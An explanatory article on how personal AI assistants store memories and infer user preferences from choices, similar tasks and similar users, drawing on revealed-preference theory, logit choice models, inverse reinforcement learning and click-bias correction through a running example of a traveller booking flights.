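# How Personal Assistants Learn User Preferences from Choices, Similar Tasks and Similar Users

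## What a personal assistant has to learn about its user

A personal assistant is a program that carries out everyday tasks for one person, such as booking travel, arranging meetings or sorting mail. Researchers have built assistants that learn from their users since the early 1990s. The best-known ones today, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to respond to requests in ordinary language and can now also operate other software. Every assistant needs a way to learn its user's preferences. A preference is what a person favours among the options in a given kind of situation, whether or not they give a reason.

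Ines has a personal assistant that books her travel, schedules her meetings and sorts her mail. She types "book my flight to Lisbon" without giving any other details. Her calendar shows a meeting there on Friday at 2 p.m., which settles the date, but five flights would get her there in time. They differ in price, departure time, stops, seats and baggage rules. Ines may care a great deal about the departure time, a little about the price and not at all about the airline. She has never written these preferences down, and she might not notice that she minds early departures until someone offers her a 6 a.m. flight. Answering questions about every detail would take her as much effort as booking the flight herself, so the assistant has to infer most of what she left out.

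### Three sources of evidence

Ines's choices are the most direct evidence of what she prefers, but a choice can also reflect poor options, an employer's budget or a present for someone else. An observed choice is any action the assistant can record that selects one course over another, such as a purchase, an edit or an accepted suggestion. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper on the feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's mail, photos and searches, lists misreading such choices among the known problems. The model may conclude from a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user likes heavy metal, when the tickets were a birthday present for a brother. It may also recommend the sequel to a book the user bought and returned the next day.

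The assistant can use what Ines did in similar tasks to guess what she wants on a trip she has never taken, but the guess fails if the two situations differ in the way that mattered to her. If she always takes the earliest flight to Frankfurt because her meetings there start at nine, that habit has no bearing on which flight she wants for a two o'clock meeting in Lisbon. Task similarity is how well a past situation predicts what the same user wants in the present one, and assistants often overestimate it. In one of Venkatachary's examples, a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. Applying a stored preference where it is irrelevant or unwanted is called over-personalisation.

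The assistant can use the choices of similar users where it has no record of Ines's own, but they mislead it where she differs from those users. User similarity is how well another person's choices predict hers. It matters most during the cold start, when the assistant has too little evidence about a new user or a new kind of task. If Ines has never taken a night train, the bookings of other frequent travellers are better than nothing, but they could lead the assistant to book her a shared compartment that she would have paid to avoid.

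### When learning pays

Inferring a user's preferences takes resources and can produce errors, which raises the question of when an assistant should learn them at all. Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok of the MIT Media Laboratory gave an answer in their 1993 paper *Learning Interface Agents*, which described one program that handled a user's email and another that managed a calendar. They modeled the programs on human assistants. A new assistant does not yet know the habits of the person or the office and may not even be useful, but takes over more of the work with experience.

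Designers at the time had two other options. They could let users write their own rules, for instance for sorting mail into folders, but users then had to notice where a rule would help, express it in an abstract language and update it as their work habits changed. Or engineers could give the assistant extensive knowledge about the application and its users in advance. This took a huge amount of work, little of which could be reused for the next application, and the assistant could not adapt to individual users. Maes and Kozierok's agents started with very little knowledge and learned from the user's actions, corrections and made-up examples. For instance, a user could teach the mail agent where to file a colleague's messages by creating a dummy message with only the sender filled in and dragging it to the right folder.

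They expected this to work only if people use the application in very repetitive ways and those ways differ greatly from user to user. The agent has no regularities to learn if behaviour doesn't repeat. If users all behave much the same way, engineers may do better to build the behaviour in once for everybody.

Only some parts of Ines's trip meet both conditions. She flies twice a month, and travellers disagree about departure times and seats, so a record of her bookings is worth keeping. Every traveller wants to land before the meeting starts, so the assistant doesn't need to learn that from Ines. She will choose a hotel for her sister's wedding only once, and her business trips may be a poor guide, but the assistant can ask her, and answering takes a few seconds.

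The 1993 experiments did little to test the argument that learning should succeed under these conditions. Maes and Kozierok ran seven calendar agents through several months' worth of meeting problems with simulated users. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok expected the inconsistencies of real people to slow the learning.

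### From learning agents to assistants with a memory

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, working on the same problem, built CAP, a calendar assistant that learned one person's scheduling habits. In 1994 the MIT group let an inexperienced agent consult the agents of other users. Each of these programs ran inside a single application and had access only to what the user did there.

Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana, smartphone assistants from the early 2010s, tried to show people useful information before they asked for it. *User Modeling for a Personal Assistant* (2015), by Guha, Gupta and colleagues, described the system behind Google Now's recommendations. The system grouped months of a person's web searches and clicks into "contexts", each a set of actions serving one information need. Some contexts were tasks with an end, such as buying a camera or planning a trip to Paris. Others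 were lasting interests, such as a football team, or habits, such as checking the traffic before the commute.

A long search history helps an assistant learn its user's interests. In a sample of 500 users, weighted towards people who searched a lot, half the queries belonged to contexts that spanned more than a month. A week of searches would miss most of the teams a person follows, and people often look up a musician long before the musician plays nearby.

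Google Now already combined all three sources of evidence. For someone planning a trip, the system looked up what other people with similar tasks had gone on to read. This reduces the need for a user to repeat a task. Ines may plan only one wedding in her life, but an assistant can learn from thousands of other people who have planned theirs. Deciding which tasks are similar is difficult, even for people. Guha and colleagues showed human raters random pairs of searches by the same user and asked whether they belonged to the same task or interest. The raters agreed that 1% of the pairs did and that 59% did not, and they disagreed on the remaining 40%.

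Language models then made it possible for an assistant to store a preference as an ordinary sentence. They also come with much of the general knowledge that engineers in 1993 would have had to enter by hand. An assistant can now work out that a traveller should arrive before her meeting without learning it from Ines, so it can focus on learning how she differs from other people.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes three versions of ChatGPT's memory. The first, from April 2024, wrote notes during a conversation and mostly needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that drew on past chats without waiting for such a request, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole memory around that process. Google announced in February 2025 that Gemini could recall earlier conversations (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored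 help with Gemini Advanced*), and connected it to mail and photos in January 2026. Claude's memory became available to all users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it*.

These assistants also carry out tasks. Claude's memory now extends to Cowork, a mode in which users hand over whole tasks, provided that Cowork runs on Anthropic's servers rather than the user's computer. When an assistant was wrong about Ines, it used to make a bad suggestion, which she could ignore, but an assistant that can complete purchases may buy her the wrong ticket.

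### How current assistants store and use what they learn

The underlying model does not change when Ines talks to it. Personalisation comes mainly from information that the software adds to the model's input alongside her request. When she asks for a flight to Lisbon, for example, the software may add "prefers to leave after nine, travels with hand luggage".

The input has a limited length, so the software has to select what to include. Gemini 3 could take in a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but Venkatachary reports that a user's mail and photos alone often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google calls choosing and condensing the relevant parts "context packing".

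Saved notes are the simplest form of storage. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Remember that I don't own a car" as an example of something to tell Gemini. ChatGPT also keeps a list of saved memories, adding some at the user's request and others unprompted. Claude used to summarise a user's conversations once a day, and a few organisations still have that version. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that the current version saves individual topics during the conversation. If Ines mentions that the Lisbon meeting has moved to Monday, Claude can use that in her next conversation.

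An assistant can also search past conversations, so nobody has to decide in advance what is worth keeping. The software finds passages in old chats that are relevant to the current request and copies them into the input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Claude does this when the user refers to an earlier discussion, and shows links to the chats it used. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches the history only when context is likely to improve the response. Gemini can extend the search to other Google services. If the user asks for restaurants near a hotel, it may look up the hotel booking in the user's mail and then check past restaurant reservations to see what the user tends to like.

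A user profile is the assistant's stored summary, in any form, of what it believes about one user. A written profile condenses many conversations into one description. ChatGPT's background process writes such a description and revises it over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement about a past trip once July is over. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the usual sights and food markets, whereas with memory it plans around wildlife and photography, specifies a hotel with good air conditioning and advises against food markets at busy hours, because this user dislikes cramped seating.

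Such examples show the system at its best. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that the score for following preferences on OpenAI's internal tests rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. That is a large gain, but the system still missed more than a quarter of the possible score on tests OpenAI designed itself.

Users can read part of what the assistant has stored. ChatGPT has a summary page, and *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in November that Gemini was getting one too. OpenAI warns that its summary is a high-level view and may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. Ines could therefore find nothing wrong on the page and still get a booking based on an old remark. Researchers have begun to audit stored memories for reasons like this.

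User-specific parameters are the rarer alternative to text. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of the research, write the behaviour of a personalised agent as

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, p_u)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing the next action $a_t$. The choice depends on the state of the outside world $s_t$ (such as the request and the flights on sale), the agent's working state $h_t$, and $p_u$, a representation of the preferences of user $u$. Without $p_u$, the formula would describe an agent that treats all users alike.

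In the products described above, $p_u$ is mostly text, but it can also be a list of numbers. A preference embedding places each user at a point in a space where people with similar tastes lie close together, and a reward vector records how much weight a user gives to different qualities of a result. Numbers can capture matters of degree that are hard to put in a sentence, such as how much extra Ines would pay to leave two hours later, but she cannot read them or correct them by crossing out a line. As documented, the memory features from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retrieve or summarise a user's material and do not fit parameters to that user. OpenAI and Google may also train their models on users' chats, depending on the settings, but this changes a model that all users share.

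An assistant can store the same fact in several places, so removing it can take more than one step. Suppose Ines once told her assistant that she never checks a bag, but now she sometimes does. If she deletes the old conversation in ChatGPT, a saved memory made from it may remain. In Claude, the memory stays until she deletes it separately. For facts that Gemini found in a connected service, Google tells users to delete the chats that mention them and disconnect the service, since Gemini could get the information again from either one.

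Personal assistants may leave sensitive facts out of memory. Google Now discarded contexts about health and other sensitive subjects. Claude does not remember health, religion, ethnicity or politics by default, though users can switch this on, and it refuses to save government ID numbers or financial account numbers even on request. Leaving out health facts keeps an assistant from bringing up an illness unasked. But a traveller who needs a wheelchair at the airport may have to say so again for every flight, even though the assistant remembers how she likes her emails formatted.

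## What a choice shows about a preference

Ines books a direct flight to Lisbon although a cheaper one stops in Madrid. Her assistant could reasonably note that she prefers direct flights. Much of what an assistant learns about its user comes from arguments of this kind: she chose A over B, so she prefers A. The argument has five premises:

- B was available.
- She knew about B, including what it was like.
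- She chose freely and for herself.
- She made no slip.
- She had a preference before she chose.

Each of them can fail on an ordinary trip. The Madrid flight may have sold out, or the booking tool may have left it off the page. Ines's employer may insist on direct flights. She may have tapped the wrong row. She may have had no view about connections until she saw the list and had to pick something.

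### Revealed preference and the last apple

The economist Paul Samuelson pioneered the study of preferences through purchases in 1938. Economists had no good way to measure utility, a number for how much a person favours an option, but they could observe what people bought. Under his approach, called revealed preference, a shopper who buys A when she could have had B reveals that she prefers A. The theory requires her to be consistent, so if Ines picks the direct flight when the Madrid flight is on offer, she shouldn't pick the Madrid flight on another day when she could have the direct one. If her choices from every possible menu are consistent, an economist can write down a ranking of the options that reproduces all her choices.

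Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the fruit basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Judged by these choices alone, her preference between an apple and nothing seems to reverse. The choices make sense because taking the last apple would be rude.

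The same thing happens when Ines travels with a colleague. If only one aisle seat is left, she leaves it to him and takes the middle seat, but if two are left, she takes one. An assistant that took the first choice to mean she prefers the middle seat to the aisle would be wrong.

One reply is that the consistency conditions apply only when changing the menu doesn't change the chooser's information about the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* mentions this reply but doubts that anyone can distinguish these cases without relying on criteria of the same type. The reply also does little to resolve the apple example, since the guest learns nothing about the first apple from seeing a second.

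A better fix is to describe the options in more detail, so that "take the last apple" and "take one of two apples" are different options and the choices no longer contradict each other. But if the assistant can add any detail it likes, no two of Ines's choices can conflict, and none of them helps predict the next. Someone has to judge which circumstances matter, because the record of choices doesn't show which ones do.

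### Choices as noisy evidence

People also contradict themselves for no reason that anyone can find in the menu. The logit choice model allows for this. An option's probability of being chosen rises with its utility, so people usually, but not always, pick what they prefer:

$$P(a \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,u(a))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta\,u(c))}$$

Here $u(a)$ is the utility of option $a$, and $C$ is the option set, the alternatives the user could have chosen and knew of when choosing. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably her choices follow her utilities. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and at very high values she almost always takes the best option. With two options the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

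$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[u(A) - u(B)])}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the probability of choosing A is 50% when the utility gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 98% when it is 4.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, traces the model to Daniel McFadden's work in 1973. In the economists' version, each option has a utility that the observer can model plus an extra amount that only the chooser knows. If the extra amounts are independent draws from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the chooser always takes the option with the highest total, the logit formula follows exactly. On this reading, Ines makes no mistakes, and her choices look random because the assistant doesn't know about her dentist's appointment. Researchers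 who study how robots learn from people use the same formula but treat people as noisily optimal, so the randomness comes from their own mistakes (for example, Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021, *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*). When Ines makes an odd booking, an assistant should look for the missing reason under the first reading and discount the booking under the second.

The model has a known weakness with near-duplicates. Suppose Ines is equally likely to take the early flight or the late one, and the booking tool lists the late flight twice because two airlines sell seats on the same plane. The formula lowers the early flight's chance from a half to a third, though her trip hasn't changed. An assistant should merge such duplicates before applying the formula. In the formula, adding an option also never changes the odds between two others, so it cannot represent the dinner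 guest unless being the last apple counts as a feature of the option.

To learn from a choice, the assistant works backwards with Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis $\theta$ about what Ines wants, multiplies it by how likely that hypothesis made her choice, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$P(\theta \mid a, C) \propto P(a \mid \theta, C)\,P(\theta)$$

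Suppose the assistant considers two hypotheses, "values directness" and "values early departure", and gives each 50%. Whichever is true, a flight with the feature she values has a utility 2 higher than one without it. Ines first picks a flight that is both direct and early over a late one with a stop. Both hypotheses predict this with probability 0.88, so the assistant learns nothing. She next picks a late direct flight over an early one with a stop. "Values directness" predicts that choice with probability 0.88 and "values early departure" with probability 0.12. The probability of directness rises to

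$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88$$

If the booking tool had hidden the flight with a stop, she could only have picked the late direct flight. Both hypotheses would have predicted that choice with certainty, so the probability of the directness hypothesis would have stayed at 50%.

| What Ines does | Probability if she values directness | Probability if she values early departure | Directness afterwards |
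|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a direct early flight over a late one with a stop | 0.88 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Then picks a late direct flight over an early one with a stop | 0.88 | 0.12 | 88% |
| The same pick, but the tool hid the flight with a stop | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The number of choices matters less than whether the hypotheses make different predictions about them. A hundred bookings like the first would leave the assistant at 50%, while two like the second would take it to 98%. The calculation also divides probability only among the hypotheses the assistant has considered. If Ines took the late direct flight because it was the cheapest, the assistant now assigns 88% probability to a false explanation, and will keep doing so until it considers price.

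### Options the user never saw

An assistant often can't tell that the booking tool hid a flight. If it wrongly assumes that Ines saw the early flight with a stop, its estimate moves to 88% without any evidence. If it assumes a 50% chance that she saw it, and her preferences had no effect on what the tool showed, the estimate is 63%. People also overlook options that are on the screen, which is a particular problem when learning from clicks on ranked lists.

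Freedman and colleagues studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person chose from. In their example, a shop stocks two packs of peanuts, and a shopper buys the one that costs more and holds fewer peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she compared the two packs will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

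They tested the idea with a simulated person and a simulated robot on four small grids containing patches of lava. The person demonstrated the best route in her option set. The robot inferred from it how she felt about lava and about long routes, while assuming a different option set, and then chose its own route. Freedman and colleagues measured regret, meaning how much worse the robot did than it would have done with the right option set. The typical (median) regret was zero, because the robot's beliefs often didn't shift enough to change its route. The averages varied a lot:

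| Robot's assumed option set | Person had the best option | Person did not have the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 | cannot occur |
| Adds options the person did not have | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Does both | −0.001 | 2.06 |

The average regret of 2.06 comes largely from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. They occur when the person's pick is the worst option in the set the robot assumes they chose from, so the robot learns the opposite of their preference. For example, Ines's company portal might offer her only two itineraries, with waits of six and nine hours, and she takes the one with the six-hour wait. Her assistant assumes she chose from the results of a public search engine, which include the six-hour wait and several shorter ones but not the nine-hour wait, so it concludes that she prefers long waits.

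Negative regret means that the wrong assumption helped. The flight example shows how this can happen. An assistant that wrongly assumes Ines turned down the hidden flight becomes 88% confident that she values directness. If she does, the assistant is right, but for a bad reason. If she values early departures instead, the same mistake leads it to start booking her onto late flights.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger set of options when in doubt, which makes the disasters rarer. I would not rely on this too much, because the peanut mistake comes from assuming too many options.

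Their option sets were also random, while real people overlook options systematically. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and that restriction alone produced a regret of 0.67. The more direct fix is to record which options the booking tool displayed. The assistant can also sometimes detect a mismatch. If Ines picks a flight outside the assistant's option set, that set is wrong, and the assistant should fall back on a cautious default.

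She may also see a flight and be mistaken about it. If she chooses a distant airport because she thinks the transfer takes ten minutes, her choice reflects a belief as well as a preference. An observer who knows one of the two can work out the other. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win, and inferred their beliefs about their chances from where they served. An assistant usually has to do the reverse, inferring preferences from assumptions about beliefs. It can make those assumptions more reliable by checking whether Ines could see the transfer time when she booked.

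### Constraints, slips and impulses

Company rules are easy to handle once the assistant knows about them. If Ines's employer caps fares at €300, she couldn't choose the roomier €450 seat, so the assistant should remove it from the option set. Her economy bookings then don't change its estimate of how much she values legroom. When she books for her father, her choice is evidence of his preferences, or of what she thinks they are, so the assistant should record it separately.

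The logit model allows for accidental choices. After two choices that favour directness, the assistant puts the probability that the user prefers directness at 98%, and one tap on the wrong row lowers it only to 88%. This works if the accidents are random, but impulses push choices in the same direction every time, so more data makes the error worse.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the problem to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. In their model of people browsing online, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one with probability $p$. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. It remains interested after each item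 with probability $q$, gets an average value $\bar{v}$ from each item while interested, and gives up $W$ per item by not doing something else. The expected length of a session and the expected benefit to the considered self are

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

as long as the benefit is positive. If it would be negative, the considered self stays away altogether.

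Suppose $\bar{v} = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$. Without impulses, the user views five items on average and gains 5. With $p = 0.8$, she views nine items on average but gains only 1. If better content instead holds her considered interest for longer, with $q = 8/9$ and no impulses, she also views nine items but gains 9. A platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish the last two cases. If it keeps making its content more tempting, sessions lengthen until $p$ passes 5/6, and then she suddenly quits.

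An assistant that sorts Ines's mail faces the same problem if she opens every fare-sale email and later regrets the time she spent. Ranking mail by what she opens would put the sales at the top. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user's considered self decides whether to visit a platform, so her decision to stop visiting gives evidence about her considered preferences that the length of her sessions did not. The assistant could also ask Ines at a quiet moment whether she wants to see the sales.

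The model is theoretical, and it treats the considered self's preferences as the user's actual ones, a judgement that Ines's clicks cannot confirm. She might reasonably say that she enjoys browsing cheap flights to places she will never visit. Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat all temptation as harmful either. In one of their examples, more tempting content is also more valuable, and the user benefits from it up to a point.

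### Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

Even if all five premises hold, a record of behaviour fits more than one account of what the person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a person's goals from their actions. It represents those goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal.

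In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give three reasons why a person's choices may not reveal their goals. A person who is indifferent to everything could choose anything, so indifference is consistent with every record of choices. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which choice is best. And the recorded situations may not separate two goals, as when Ines books flights that are both direct and early.

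The logit model helps distinguish a preference from indifference, because an indifferent traveller would pick each flight equally often and would be unlikely to choose a steady run of direct flights. But the model can't determine the scale of utility. Its formula contains only the product of $\beta$ and utility, so it can't distinguish a traveller who cares a lot and chooses carelessly from one who cares a little and chooses carefully. Choices also reveal only differences in utility, not levels. These limits matter little for most purposes. The assistant can still estimate how much extra Ines would pay for a direct flight, because $\beta$ cancels out when the assistant divides the weight she gives to directness by the weight she gives to money.

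Decisions that unfold over time are harder. Suppose Ines keeps flying with one airline because its points give her access to a lounge. Her true reward function $r$ contains only the lounge. Rawat and Rust show that anyone can construct another that fits her behaviour equally well:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

Here $s$ is her present situation, $a$ is her action, $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. $h$ can be any function. The new terms add credit for the situation she is heading for and subtract it when she leaves that situation, so they never change which course of action is best. With a suitable $h$, Ines gets credit for booking a cheap fare because the fare earns points.

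The two reward functions lead to different choices once the airline stops awarding points on cheap fares. Ines would switch to another airline. The constructed function fitted her past choices perfectly, but it still attaches the old credit to the booking, so an assistant using it would keep her with the same airline.

One remedy is to observe people in varied situations. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant, which has no practical effect. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which observing only two agents is enough to determine their rewards up to a constant. The agents have the same rewards, but their actions have different consequences or they discount the future differently. Ines's assistant can therefore learn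 more from a trip with unusual options than from another routine one.

Another remedy is to add assumptions. Economists often fix the reward of one option in every situation, for instance by setting "stay at home" to zero, and can then calculate the rewards of the other options. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, even though the model fits every observed choice.

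Sometimes the assistant doesn't need to identify a unique reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all the plausible reward functions may lead to the same outcome in a given application. Rawat and Rust cite work in which researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. New drives probably resemble recorded ones closely enough that much of the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter.

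These remedies assume that people choose more or less sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational a person is. They split behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Ines may book direct flights because she likes them and chooses well, because she hates them and reliably chooses what she hates, or because she wants nothing and books them out of habit. All three accounts predict the same bookings in every situation, so observing her on more varied trips wouldn't show which one is true.

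Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account doesn't solve the problem either. Adding two minus signs to a computer program that describes the sensible Ines makes it describe an Ines who hates direct flights and chooses badly, so the second program is barely longer. The account with no preferences at all is among the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a realistic description of human biases would be long, so favoring simple accounts would count against it.

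Their answer is that observers need "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. A language model has probably learned many of them from human writing. An assistant still needs such assumptions when it asks Ines what she wants, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret, but it is fairly safe to assume she usually means what she says.

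### Preferences that form during the choice

The remaining premise is that Ines had a preference before she chose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. It proves results for two kinds of learner.

The first learner makes choices that, on average, approach the best available. An assistant that predicts she will want whatever she chose last time does almost as well as she does. But no method can reliably infer how much she values each option. If Ines ends up choosing the 10 a.m. flight every time, nobody can tell from her choices whether she loves it or finds it slightly less bad than the others.

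The second learner chooses according to the logit model, using estimates of her own utilities that improve over time. She sometimes picks an option other than her favourite, and she does so more often when the alternatives are close to it in utility. An assistant can therefore recover her utilities from how often she picks each option, once it sets their sum to a fixed value. Both results are mathematical and use no human data. They suggest that an assistant can copy a new traveller's latest habit long before it knows how much she would give up to keep it.

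Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, go further and ask how an assistant can help a preference form. In their model, CoPref, each user has a list of features she has an opinion on, which starts short and grows in response to what the assistant does. For some features, such as price, the assistant only needs to ask. For others it needs to show examples, because the user knows what she likes when she sees it. For a third group it needs to explain the feature, as when a shopper has never heard of the difference between viscose and lyocell.

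A study tested the idea with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once, though they needed it for different features. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study was small, and any written answer counted as a preference, so some participants may have written something just to finish the round.

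Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test in which AI shopping assistants talk to simulated users about clothes, films or books. Each of the 300 simulated users has a target, the last item a real person bought or rated highly. The assistant talks with the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, judging only by the features she has formed an opinion about. The assistant succeeds if she picks the target.

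Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received the user's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to help the user form them. On this second task, the highest score by any of the five models in any product category was GPT-5.2's 56% on clothes. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but they hardly ever explained anything, so users never formed opinions on the technical features. When the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 36% to 46%.

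When Saracay and colleagues gave two of the models each user's rating history, both scored lower in all three categories, so past choices did not make up for a poor conversation. GPT-4.1 mini's score on films fell from 46% to 24%. The model's users also formed fewer opinions, perhaps because it relied on the history instead of telling them about the options.

CoShop doesn't test whether a conversation can change a user's preferences. Each simulated user has a fixed target from the start, so the conversation can only uncover preferences that the test's designers already know. A real traveller might come to value different things depending on which flights her assistant shows her first and how it describes them. If Ines starts avoiding short connections after her assistant explains how often people miss them, the preference is hers, but the record should include the explanation along with the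 booking.

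## Clicks, edits, replies and silence as evidence

When Ines picks one of five flights, her assistant can list the four she turned down. Most of her actions don't come with a list of alternatives, such as when she shortens an email the assistant drafted, asks it to try again, or scrolls past a hotel it suggested. Much of this is implicit feedback, which is evidence of a preference from behaviour she did not mean as an answer to the assistant. To learn from it, the assistant has to work out what else she could have done.

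### Feedback as a choice from an implied option set

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed treating human feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody presents the set. Their simplest example is a person who switches off a robot. If she had done nothing, the robot would have carried on. Switching it off makes it stay where it is, so she preferred a stationary robot to whatever it was about to do.

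The assistant first guesses what options the user had, then maps each option to the behaviour it would lead to. The logit choice model then applies as before, with the utility of that behaviour as the utility of the option.

What an act means can depend on what else the person could have done. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but if the person had wanted that, they would have said so. People also tend to reward and punish relative to what they expected, so a thumbs-down from Ines may mean only that the assistant usually finds her something better. How she chooses to respond is evidence too. If she cancels a booking when she could have asked for another seat, a different seat probably wouldn't have been enough.

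Jeon and colleagues expect this approach to cover many kinds of feedback, but not all. They also warn that an implied option set is a guess, and a wrong guess can lead the assistant to learn the wrong preference, as happened in Freedman and colleagues' lava grids.

| What Ines does | What she was choosing between | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a flight | The flights she looked at, or none of them | It was at the top, or she was curious |
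| Buys a ticket | The fares she knew of, or not buying | Her employer's rules, or a trip for someone else |
| Accepts a suggested hotel | Accepting it, or searching for another | Searching takes time |
| Ignores a suggested hotel | Accepting it, declining it, or leaving it for later | She never saw it, or already has a room |
| Edits a draft | Sending it as it was, or any version she had time to write | A fact in it was wrong or had changed |
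| Sends a follow-up message | Using the reply, asking for changes, or giving up | She has moved on to the next part of the task |
| Does nothing | Objecting, or letting the result stand | She didn't look, or objecting was too much trouble |

A purchase is usually better evidence than a click, because a careless click costs nothing. But purchases are rarer, and the assistant often can't see the constraints on them.

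### Clicks and where people look

People can only click on what they see, and they look at the top of a list more often than the bottom. An assistant that counts raw clicks will therefore tend to keep showing first whatever it already shows first. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, corrected for this examination bias. In the simplest version of their model, a person clicks on an item if she looks at it and finds it relevant:

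$$P(\text{click on item } i \text{ in place } k) = p_k \times r_i$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that she looks at place $k$, and $r_i$ is the probability that she clicks on item $i$ if she looks at it. Dividing the click rate by $p_k$ gives $r_i$. This method is called inverse propensity weighting because statisticians call $p_k$ a propensity and each click gets a weight of $1/p_k$.

Suppose a flight in first place gets 18 clicks per 100 displays, and a flight in fifth place gets 9. Users look at first place 90% of the time and at fifth place 30% of the time.

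| | First place | Fifth place |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 100 displays | 18 | 9 |
| Chance that users look | 90% | 30% |
| Weight of each click | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Corrected click rate | 20% | 30% |

The order reverses. The fifth flight got half as many clicks, but people who saw it were more likely to want it.

This conclusion depends heavily on the 30% figure. If users looked at fifth place 45% of the time, the two flights would tie, and above that the first flight would stay ahead. The correction also magnifies random variation. If the assistant had displayed each flight only 100 times, the ten-point gap would be about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

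Joachims and colleagues estimated how often people look at each place in a list of results. For a week, on a live search engine for scientific articles, they swapped the top result with one from a random place further down. In the example above, moving the first flight to fifth place would cut its clicks from 18 to 6 per 100 displays, so people look at fifth place a third as often as at first, and this ratio is enough for ranking.

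In their simulations, a ranking program trained on corrected clicks came close to one trained on human relevance ratings as the data grew. A program trained on raw clicks hardly improved with more data, because the extra clicks carried the same bias. With little data, however, raw clicks worked better, since the correction gave a few clicks far down the list very large weights. Capping the weights helped. Overestimating how often people look at the lower places was safer than underestimating it. On the live search engine, the program trained on corrected clicks beat the existing hand-tuned ranking.

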